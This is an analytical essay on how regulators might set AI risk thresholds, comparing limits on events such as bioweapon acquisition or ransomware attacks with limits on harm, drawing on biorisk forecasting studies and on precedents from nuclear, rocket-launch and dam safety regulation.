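In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts of a much later step than acquisition. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Because this event is defined by its harm, they had to consider everything from the number of attempts to how far the disease would spread.

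The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also had strong safeguards and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

The historical record can't settle which of these figures is right. An annual risk of 0.3% would give an 86% chance of 50 years without such an epidemic, and a risk of 1.5% would still give a 47% chance. If the definition includes accidents, the past 50 years may even have contained one. Many scientists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977 began with a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, and the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. In both cases, researchers can estimate the deaths better than they can establish the cause.

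The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute soon found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But a later survey by the same institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again had a median forecast of 0.3%. Its slightly broader question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The survey's 77 forecasters may not have known about the o3 result, or may have thought that test scores mattered less.

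They also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

Parry and colleagues asked the same people to predict the results of the novice trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

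The forecasters also estimated how the risk of an outbreak would depend on the results of a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold rise in laboratory success, from 5% to 25%, therefore only about doubled the estimated risk.

These answers roughly fit a simple model in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices and the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. The 0.2 points could include attacks by experts and laboratory accidents, which the survey counted as human-caused. If the model is right, a threshold on novices' success would miss most of the present risk.

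Expected deaths also depend on the size of the epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario where AI helps attackers plan and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people instead, the same rise in likelihood would add only 850 expected deaths a year. A summary of the same report gives a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 expected deaths, which implies 2 million per epidemic.

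### Why the evidence was too thin for a biological limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed a trigger for cyberattacks but couldn't yet propose one for biological attacks. For cybercrime, analysts can roughly check the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage against incident reports. For sophisticated biological attacks, the paper considers the number of attempts effectively zero. Nobody has observed a complete success, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate all three numbers, but they have no attacks to check their estimates against.

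The paper also reports that no existing test could play the role that the simulated company network does for cyberattacks. Such a test would have to cover every stage, be accepted by several companies, and not already be mastered by the best models. The closest were Anthropic's trials with human experts, in which people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their written plans as people without it. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

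The paper describes what a future trigger would require but does not set a limit. Experts would first estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. The trigger could apply if, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, AI doubled the chance of completing the whole attack. AI would also have to help mainly at the practical stages that now hold attackers back, because better planning alone may barely change the chance of success.

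Such a trigger would still not set a limit on how often anyone acquires a weapon. A doubling could raise the annual probability from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 5% to 10%. Trials can measure the ratio fairly well, but setting a risk threshold also requires the baseline probability, which is the number the historical record leaves most uncertain.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds have the same gap. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, covers significant help for more capable groups, with weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic has treated its leading models as past CB-1 since May 2025, as a precaution. In April 2026, it judged that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Claude Mythos Preview had crossed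 CB-2. It added that many models already provide "significant help" if CB-2 is read very literally, and that it would probably revise the wording.

Neither judgement shows how often anyone acquires a bioweapon. A model could cross both thresholds in a year when nobody tries to make one, and a group could acquire one without help from AI.

### How much easier acquisition is to estimate

An estimate of acquisitions needs fewer inputs than an estimate of deaths. To see how much this helps, suppose experts know the number of attempts a year within a factor of 10, the chance of passing each stage within a factor of 3, and the average number of deaths per successful attack within a factor of 100. If these errors are independent, the six stages in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* give the following results:

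| Quantity per year | What experts have to estimate | Known within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that obtain material | Attempts and two stages | 16 |
| Groups that obtain a working weapon | Attempts and four stages | 24 |
| Deaths | Attempts, six stages and deaths per attack | 330 |

On these assumptions, the error factor for deaths is about 14 times the one for weapons and about 20 times the one for material. Most of the difference comes from the number of deaths per attack.

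Estimates of the average death toll per successful attack can easily differ by a factor of 100. If one successful attack in 100 kills a million people and the others kill five each, the average is about 10,000 deaths. If only one in 1,000 is that deadly, the average is about 1,000. There are too few known cases to tell which is closer to the truth, and the figure of a million is also a guess.

Acquisition is therefore easier to estimate than deaths, probably by a factor of ten or more, but the estimate is still poor. If the best guess is that a group obtains a weapon once in 50 years, an error factor of 24 means the annual frequency could be anywhere from 1 in 1,200 to nearly 1 in 2. A regulator who set the limit at 1 in 100 couldn't tell whether the actual frequency was within it, and would find it even harder to estimate how much one AI model had added.

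## Why an acceptable level is harder to set for events

A group that obtains a biological weapon but never uses it has killed nobody with it. People object to the acquisition mainly because of the deaths that could follow, and they object to most other potentially harmful events for a similar reason.

This probably explains the second claim in the footnote, that an acceptable level is even more complicated to choose for events than for harm. A regulator who limits harm has to judge how much harm is acceptable. If she limits events, she has to make the same judgement and also estimate severity given the event, meaning the probability of each amount of harm that could follow once the event has happened. Those probabilities differ between events and change as people improve their defences.

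### From permitted damage to permitted attacks

If the regulator cares only about the average harm in a year, she can convert one limit into the other by division:

permitted events a year = permitted harm a year ÷ average harm per event

Say she has decided that AI may add up to $500 million of ransomware damage a year. The number of attacks she can allow depends on what an attack costs:

| Average damage per attack | Permitted attacks a year |
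|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 1,000 |
| $5 million | 100 |
| $50 million | 10 |

If her best guess is $5 million but it could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the right limit could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 attacks.

A regulator that would accept $500 million of damage, and assumes each attack costs $5 million on average, would set a limit of 100 attacks. Checking that a developer's forecast of 60 attacks is below 100 is therefore the same as checking that 60 × $5 million is less than $500 million. If an attack really costs $50 million on average, a developer that confidently forecasts 60 attacks complies with the rule while its model adds $3 billion of damage, six times what the regulator meant to allow. The uncertainty about damage has moved from the estimate to the threshold, where it is easier to overlook because 100 looks exact and doesn't show what the regulator assumed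 about damage.

The assumption also goes out of date. If firms start keeping backups offline and the average damage halves, the limit should rise to 200 attacks, or the rule becomes twice as strict as she intended. A harm threshold could stay at $500 million. She might also struggle to explain to victims why she now tolerates twice as many attacks, even though the total damage is the same.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to defend event limits for rocket launches. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) limited the chance that dangerous debris hits a ship to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that it hits an aircraft to 1 in a million. One commenter objected that such limits could be much too strict or too lax, depending on details such as how large an area of the ship counts as vulnerable. ACTA, a firm that analyses launch risks, asked why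 people on ships should face more risk than people on land. The FAA defended the event limit by citing a harm limit. It replied that people on ships don't face more risk, because another rule caps every person's chance of becoming a casualty at 1 in a million per launch, wherever they are.

### Precedents for deaths

A regulator who limits deaths can at least look at what other regulators have done. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing a level: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied, so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

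This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since regulators who copy each other haven't reached the figure independently. "One in a million" can also cover different periods. AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency applies the figure to a whole lifetime. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years.

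Regulators don't agree even roughly on an acceptable level of risk for accidents that kill many people. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) surveyed limits for such accidents and recommended its own for moving natural gas by rail. The table compares that recommendation with two of the official limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

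| Activity | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Natural gas by rail, US (recommended) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The acceptable levels differ by a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may reflect what each limit covers, because a limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for a whole transport network. But according to the survey, no mathematical model can determine whether a level of risk is acceptable, and the decision is subjective.

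In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts on AI about 98 statements on thresholds, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts tended to agree that thresholds should be justified (average 1.42) but reached no consensus on how to justify them. They also tended to agree that risk thresholds from other industries don't apply to AI (average 0.82).

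One could object to the argument about severity that harm limits also rest on disputed values. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised the first version of Anthropic's safety policy for defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without rigorously justifying those figures. In the ransomware example, not knowing the average damage changed the limit by a factor of 100, which is small compared with the disagreement over 1,000 deaths.

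Harm thresholds are hard to set, as this reply shows, but event thresholds are no easier. Someone who derives a limit on attacks from a limit on damage still has to settle how much damage is acceptable, and also has to estimate how severe the attacks would be.

A regulator could try to avoid both steps by starting from the number of events people already live with. American nuclear regulators do something like this for deaths, aiming to keep the risk of prompt death from a nuclear plant below 0.1% of the risk people already face from other accidents. Similarly, if firms suffer 10,000 ransomware attacks a year, a regulator could let AI add 1%, or 100 attacks, without putting a price on any of them.

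Limiting the increase in attacks to a percentage of the present number works only if attacks made with AI do about as much damage as the others. The regulator would also need a reason to choose 1% instead of 10%, and the obvious reason is how much harm the extra attacks would do. The present number isn't a guide to what people find acceptable either, since firms and police are trying to reduce it. For an event that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control, there is no present number to start from.

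### When large accidents count for more

Dividing by the average treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as no worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The Dutch nuclear authority, among others, rejects that view. Many regulators set a separate limit for each size of accident, which makes the conversion to events harder. For each size, the regulator has to divide the permitted frequency by the chance that the event leads to an accident that large, then use the lowest result as the limit on the event.

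To see how this works, take the upper limits recommended for natural gas by rail and apply them to the acquisition of a biological weapon, with invented chances of what happens next:

| Deaths | Permitted frequency of accidents this large | Chance that an acquisition leads to one | Permitted frequency of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 20% | 1 in 2,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million years | 2% | 1 in 20,000 years |
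| 10,000 or more | 1 in 10 million years | 1% | 1 in 100,000 years |

The bottom row gives the lowest frequency, so the limit is one acquisition in 100,000 years. If the chance of 10,000 deaths were 10% instead of 1%, the limit would be one in a million years. If it were 0.1%, the middle row would give the lowest frequency, and the limit would be one in 20,000 years. The limit therefore depends mostly on how often an acquisition ends in a very large disaster, and there are no past cases to estimate that from.

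### Dividing a limit among scenarios

A regulator who starts with one total can divide it among scenarios, but she then has to decide how much each one gets.

The FAA used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each 30 in a million. It later merged them into a single limit of 100 in a million, following NASA and the US Air Force. The Air Force had made the same change after more than 5,000 launches.

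A Falcon 9 launch described in the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* shows what was wrong with separate limits for debris, gas and blast. The estimated risk was 86 in a million, nearly all of it from debris and mostly from flying the rocket's first stage back to Cape Canaveral. This was within the Air Force's combined limit but almost three times the separate limit for debris. The risks from gas and blast were far below their limits, but the unused allowance couldn't be applied to debris.

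The FAA could merge the three limits because it already measured all of them in expected casualties. A regulator of AI who limits events has no such common unit, so she might divide her $500 million like this:

| Event | Share of permitted damage | Average damage | Permitted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack on a firm | $300 million | $5 million | 60 a year |
| Invoice fraud | $150 million | $20,000 | 7,500 a year |
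| Attack on critical infrastructure | $50 million | $3 billion | 1 in 60 years |

A model that adds 80 ransomware attacks and nothing else exceeds the first limit, even though its $400 million of damage is within the total. Letting developers trade 250 frauds for one ransomware attack would solve this, but it would again weight events by their average damage.

She should also avoid making her limits look more exact than they are. The FAA states its limit to one significant figure, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million passes, because the figure rounds down to 1 in 10,000. ACTA complained that this loosened the limit by 50%. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. Even for the Delta II rocket, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches, estimates made with accepted methods ranged from under 2% to over 4% for the chance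 of failure on its next launch. If a limit of 60 attacks rests on a damage figure known only within a factor of 10, the limit could as easily be 6 or 600.

She also has to divide the threshold among developers, whichever kind she chooses. Kasirzadeh warns that a family of models could together exceed a catastrophic threshold even if each model stays below it. If ten companies are each allowed to add 100 attacks, together they can add 1,000, at a cost of $5 billion.

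Setting limits in proportion to a company's size would create a different problem, which the Federal Railroad Administration report describes for railways. A Dutch method divides a route's risk by its length, so a longer route may pass while a shorter one with the same expected number of deaths fails. A limit on attacks per million users would favour the largest AI companies in the same way.

### Comparing safety measures

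Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that they can express different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. A company can then spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Event thresholds lose this advantage.

A company might be able to afford only one of two measures. The first would prevent 20 ransomware attacks a year. The second would reduce the yearly chance that someone obtains a biological weapon by 0.01 percentage points. If each attack does $5 million of damage, the first measure prevents $100 million of damage a year. The second saves an average of one life a year if obtaining the weapon leads to 10,000 deaths on average, or 100 lives if it leads to a million. If the company values a life at $10 million, the second measure is worth either $10 million or $1 billion a year, which is a tenth as much as the first or ten times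 as much. With a threshold for each event, the company could check whether it was within each limit, but it couldn't determine which measure to buy.

Measuring harm solves only part of this problem. Deaths and dollars are still different units until someone puts a price on a life, and the railway report rejects cost-benefit limits partly because they require that price. Koessler and colleagues also concede that companies could allocate their spending consistently by estimating risks, without setting any threshold. A company could therefore use event thresholds to decide on releases and rough estimates of harm to decide on spending, so the problem is a fairly minor drawback of event thresholds.

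### Fewer attacks, nearly the same damage

A more serious problem is that a developer can meet an event threshold by preventing the least harmful events. Suppose a model adds 200 ransomware attacks a year, of which 180 cost $0.5 million each and 20 cost $45.5 million each. The total damage is $1 billion, an average of $5 million per attack. The model is at twice the limit whether the regulator allows 100 attacks a year or $500 million in damage a year.

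The developer then adds a filter that stops 100 of the small attacks. The developer now meets the event threshold exactly, but the damage has fallen by only 5%, to $950 million.

The developer may not have intended this, since unskilled criminals who make crude requests may be the easiest to catch. It is still an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues saw this as a problem for AI thresholds in general, with an average agreement of 1.20.

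A second limit, on attacks that cost more than $10 million, would stop the developer from ignoring large attacks. But this limit defines events by their harm, so the regulator would need to know how much each attack cost.

Developers can also get around a harm threshold by making optimistic assumptions about damage. If a company assumes that an attack costs $2.5 million instead of $5 million, its estimate of harm halves without any change to the model. The same experts were even more worried about conflicts of interest, where agreement averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. A company at least has to prevent some attacks to meet an event threshold honestly. A regulator who can't check damage estimates might therefore reasonably prefer the event threshold, especially if she adds a separate limit on large attacks.

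### Events that the law already bans

Governments don't usually ask how many biological weapons private groups may have. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons, and many countries make possession a crime. If the acceptable number is zero, estimating the severity of the harm seems unnecessary.

But these bans apply to the people who would obtain the weapon. An AI developer affects only how likely they are to succeed, and it can't reduce that likelihood to zero while offering a model that knows any biology. Textbook publishers and laboratory equipment sellers can't reduce it to zero either. The developer therefore needs a limit above zero, such as the 0.01% increase in Koessler and colleagues' example. Justifying a limit of 0.01% instead of 0.001% requires an estimate of how many people might die.

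A regulator could avoid naming a number by requiring developers to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but it would still need to estimate severity. The rule, which began in British safety law, requires a company to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a screening system costs $20 million a year and reduces the chance of an acquisition by 0.01 percentage points. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on whether the system saves one life a year or 100.

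A ban makes one part of the decision easier, because nobody has to weigh the benefits of the banned event itself. It may settle the matter completely when the event is wrong regardless of its consequences. Someone who believes that making a sexual deepfake without consent wrongs the person depicted can object without knowing how many of the images will leak. For someone with this belief, a limit on such images is no harder to set than a limit on injuries, so the footnote's second claim is false for events of this kind.

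### Assuming the worst about severity

If the regulator can't find out what an attack costs, she could assume a high figure, such as $50 million. She would then allow only 10 attacks a year, and the damage would almost certainly stay below $500 million.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects risk limits from many fields, argues that abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates when the risk is a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

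But if an attack actually costs $5 million, the cautious limit of 10 attacks holds damage to $50 million, a tenth of what the regulator was willing to accept. To prevent the other 90 attacks, developers may have to restrict features that programmers and security staff use every day. Such restrictions may be justified to avoid a pandemic, but they are harder to justify for ransomware.

A cautious figure is also hardest to find for a pandemic, because its death toll has no certain maximum below the world's population. If the limit is one expected death a year and each acquisition is assumed to cause eight billion deaths, the formula would allow one acquisition every eight billion years. To use a lower figure, such as a million deaths, the regulator would have to judge how bad the worst cases are, which it was trying to avoid.

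German rules for hazardous industrial plants show how a regulator can leave out the worst cases. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, Germany bases the required distance between a plant and its surroundings on a set of reference accidents, without estimating how often accidents happen. The distances are clear and easy to check, but they don't account for larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank, because the reference set excludes them.

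It is safer to assume a maximum when the operator can enforce it. Under the American launch rules now in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, one way for an operator to protect against a disaster is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. If this held for the whole flight, the rocket could fail one time in ten and still meet the overall limit:

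0.0001 expected casualties per launch ÷ 0.001 per failure = 0.1 failures per launch

An operator can keep the figure that low by flying over empty ocean. An AI developer has much less control over where criminals strike or how well their victims have prepared.

### One severity estimate for every developer

Even if severity is hard to estimate, a regulator could estimate it once for all developers. Each developer would then only have to estimate how many events its model adds. Governments are well placed to estimate severity because they know more than companies about attackers and which parts of society are vulnerable. Having a regulator do this would also prevent companies from choosing their own damage figures.

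Regulators in other fields share the work with companies in a similar way. They typically set baseline limits first, and companies then add their own, according to a survey in the records of the California Public Utilities Commission. For buildings, engineers have set limits on events that also account for severity. Under an American standard listed in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the target for the mildest type of structural failure is about 1 in 8,000 a year for a storage shed but 1 in 200,000 for a hospital. An engineer who knows what a building is for can look up its target without estimating how many people a collapse would kill.

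A building's use is easy to see and rarely changes, whereas AI models differ in whom they help criminals attack. Suppose two models each add 80 ransomware attacks a year. One mostly helps amateurs extort small shops, and each attack does $0.5 million of damage. The other helps skilled groups attack large companies, and each attack does $50 million of damage. The first model adds $40 million of damage a year and the second adds $4 billion, but both are within a limit of 100 attacks. Using the average damage across all ransomware attacks would give the wrong estimate for both models.

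The regulator could instead publish the average damage for each type of attack and victim, and update the figures every year as defences change. Developers would multiply their estimated number of events by these averages, add up the results and compare the total with $500 million. That would be a harm threshold, because the limit is in dollars, but developers would still estimate only events. The published averages could be wrong by a factor of 10, as before. But everyone could see and challenge them, and the regulator could correct them without having to decide again how much damage is acceptable.

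## How nuclear and dam regulators set limits on events

American nuclear regulators started from a limit on deaths. They estimated how likely a nearby resident would be to die after a severe accident, then used that estimate to set limits on accidents at every plant of the same general type. These limits on events are called surrogate limits, and they are chosen so that a plant that meets them also meets the limit on deaths.

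### Why a 1980 proposal limited accidents as well as deaths

Soon after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical safety goals. The committee proposed a trial set in 1980. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes that set in detail.

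The proposal limited deaths, both for the most exposed individuals and for society. It also limited how often a reactor could enter certain "hazard states". The goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The proposal also limited the chance that a large amount of radioactive material would escape once the fuel had melted.

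The committee doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that melting was far rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years, since sabotage, an earthquake or several failures at once could defeat a plant's defences. It therefore wanted operators both to prevent melting and to contain its effects. If the only limit were one large release in a million reactor-years, an operator could claim that its fuel would almost never melt and then build a weak containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Separate limits prevent this, and the committee hoped that limits at several points would also partly compensate for risk estimates it expected to be very uncertain.

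The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed the same figure for severe core damage in 1981, partly to avoid the accidents themselves. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once every few decades across the whole industry, to spare neighbours stress and limit economic losses. Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, so it would hardly have counted against a limit on deaths alone.

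When the NRC proposed its own goals in 1982, it included a limit on core melting because studies of accident risk were very uncertain, especially about consequences. This reason is essentially the footnote's first claim, that events are easier to estimate than harm.

### The 1986 goals

The NRC's final policy, in 1986, dropped the limit on melting. It kept two numerical objectives, both about deaths:

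- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, converts these percentages into yearly risks. The NRC has historically put an American's yearly risk of accidental death at 5 in 10,000 and of fatal cancer at 2 in 1,000. A plant may therefore add up to 5 in 10 million to the yearly risk of prompt death and up to 2 in a million to the yearly risk of fatal cancer.

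Limits defined this way change when the background risk changes. The risk of accidental death had risen to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the policy would therefore let reactors impose more risk, though White doubts that overdoses belong in the total. Cancer deaths have fallen to about 1.4 in 1,000, which would make the cancer objective stricter.

### From deaths to core damage

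To check a plant directly against these objectives, analysts estimate how often accidents would damage the core, then how much radioactive material would escape, and finally what doses people outside the plant would receive. White explains that the third stage was difficult to maintain and use, so the NRC adopted limits that operators could check after the first two.

The derivation uses a detailed study of one plant, Surry in Virginia. For prompt deaths, NRC staff assumed that a single worst-case accident accounts for all the risk. In this accident, the containment fails early and a large release reaches the neighbours before they can evacuate. The Surry study gave a person nearby a 3% chance of dying promptly after such a release, so the permitted frequency is:

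(5 in 10 million) ÷ 0.03 = 1.67 in 100,000 per reactor-year

The staff rounded this down to 1 in 100,000.

For cancer, they assumed that people evacuate in time to avoid prompt death, but that every case of core damage leads to a large release. The worst case in the Surry study gave a person nearby a 0.4% chance of dying from cancer as a result:

(2 in a million) ÷ 0.004 = 5 in 10,000 per reactor-year

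They rounded this down to 1 in 10,000. The table sets out both calculations.

| | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Yearly risk a plant may add | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance of death after the assumed accident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Permitted frequency before rounding | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Surrogate limit per reactor-year | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 |

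The advisory committee had already proposed a figure of 1 in 10,000 for core melting in 1980, before the calculation was done. The calculation is therefore more useful as evidence that the core-damage figure is strict enough than as an explanation of where the figure came from.

### How much margin the limits contain

Rounding alone makes the limit on large early releases 1.7 times stricter than the calculation requires, and the limit on core damage five times stricter. Assuming the worst accident adds a further margin, because most accidents would be less deadly.

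White lists the accidents that contributed most to the risk at Surry. The one that supplied the 3% figure accounted for only 8% of the risk of prompt death. The average chance of death across the listed accidents, weighted by how often each would happen, is about 1.1%. If a plant had the same mix of accidents and a large early release exactly once in 100,000 years, it would impose a yearly risk of about 1.1 in 10 million, less than a quarter of what the goal allows.

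The margin for cancer is much larger. The accident behind the 0.4% figure would happen about once in 1.5 billion years and accounts for 0.2% of the cancer risk. The weighted average for the listed accidents is about 0.03%, so a plant at the core-damage limit with that mix of accidents would impose roughly a seventieth of the permitted cancer risk.

The Surry study included an accident slightly worse for prompt deaths than the one the staff chose. It carried a 3.4% chance of prompt death, but the staff did not class it as an early release. Using it would have produced a limit of 1.47 in 100,000, which still rounds down to 1 in 100,000.

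All of these margins come from one plant. Another plant might have a different containment or a slower evacuation, and White notes that data from that plant would probably give different limits. The NRC accepted this because it wanted a simple benchmark for reactors of one general type.

### The trouble with "large"

The 1986 policy also suggested a general guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it, and in 1989 they suggested that a large release was one that could cause at least one early death outside the plant. The Commission then asked for a definition based on the release itself, so that it wouldn't depend on the plant's location.

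By 1993, the staff had concluded that any definition of a "large" release would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals on deaths. For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a "large" release kills one of them. The average chance of death for each resident, if a release happens, is then 1 in 1,000. If such releases happen once in a million years, each resident's yearly risk is 1 in a billion, or 1/500 of the goal for prompt deaths.

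This conflicted with the advisory committee's condition that surrogate limits should not be so strict that they amount to a new policy. The Commission ended the search for a definition in June 1993.

The NRC later replaced the large release with the large *early* release. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had introduced the term in 1995 and defined it by the size of the leak and its timing in hours. In 1997, NRC staff defined it as a significant release that happens before people nearby can effectively evacuate and that could cause prompt health effects. This definition fits the goal better, because people who have already left are unlikely to die promptly. It also makes the frequency of the event depend partly on how fast people can evacuate, not just on the reactor.

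### Contaminated land

A nuclear accident can ruin farms and towns without killing many people. The limit on large early releases doesn't cover a release that starts after everyone has evacuated, even though that release could still make the land unusable. The core-damage limit makes such accidents rarer, but the NRC didn't derive either limit from an acceptable amount of economic loss.

The NRC considered filling this gap more than once. In 2000, the staff acknowledged that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but advised against one because they couldn't predict the consequences of severe accidents well enough. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the staff gave the Commission the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage. Most of the advisory committee supported this option, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on weighing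 costs and benefits.

The reason the NRC staff gave in 2000 weakens the case for using surrogate limits instead of estimates of harm. The NRC could derive limits for deaths because it had usable estimates of how likely people were to die. For contaminated land, it had neither a good estimate of severity nor an agreed acceptable level.

### New reactors and the Part 53 rule

The surrogate limits are based on large reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type that makes up the existing American fleet, and they fit some newer designs badly. In certain molten-salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so "core melt" doesn't describe an accident. The Commission accepted in 1990 that different types of reactor might need different surrogates.

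In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule that would work for any type of advanced reactor. The staff's 2023 draft returned to the goals on deaths and would have made them legally binding for the first time. The commissioners rejected that requirement. White also opposed it, arguing that it would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed risk analysis and rule out other ways of showing that a reactor is safe. His employer had asked the NRC for a more flexible rule.

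The NRC affirmed the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants propose their own risk measures and the objectives these must meet. The provision requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC, but gives no number (eCFR). One commissioner had suggested that applicants could use the goals on deaths, the frequency of core damage or of large releases, or a new measure they justify themselves.

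Under Part 53, applicants must therefore argue for a limit on events or on harm, and the NRC decides whether it is good enough. The agency has since asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes approaches its staff would accept. It also proposed changes to Part 53 in July 2026 as part of a wider overhaul. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commissioners hope to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

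For very small reactors, the NRC has proposed an entry test that doesn't use accident frequencies. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident. The applicant can use a deliberately pessimistic hypothetical accident to show this. The test limits how severe an accident can be, assuming one happens, which works only if the reactor is too small to do much damage even in a severe accident.

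### Two limits for dams

In the western states, the US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious damage. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set limits on both events and harm. The yearly probability that a dam fails should be below 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss of life should be below 0.001 deaths a year.

Engineers first describe each way a dam could fail, such as water seeping through cracked rock and carrying away soil until the dam collapses. For each one, they estimate the probability step by step, then how many people the failure would kill. They then add up the expected deaths across all kinds of failure. The Bureau doesn't use an average death toll for the whole dam, because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner".

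The table shows which limit is stricter for dams that would kill different numbers of people.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Failure limit per year | Frequency allowed by the life-loss limit | Guideline that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
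| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

The failure limit protects people below remote dams. If a failure would kill one person, the life-loss limit alone would allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each year, exposing that person to ten times the risk the Bureau considers reasonable. The Bureau justifies its figure of 1 in 10,000 per year by comparing it with the average American's yearly risk of death from all causes, which is about 90 times higher.

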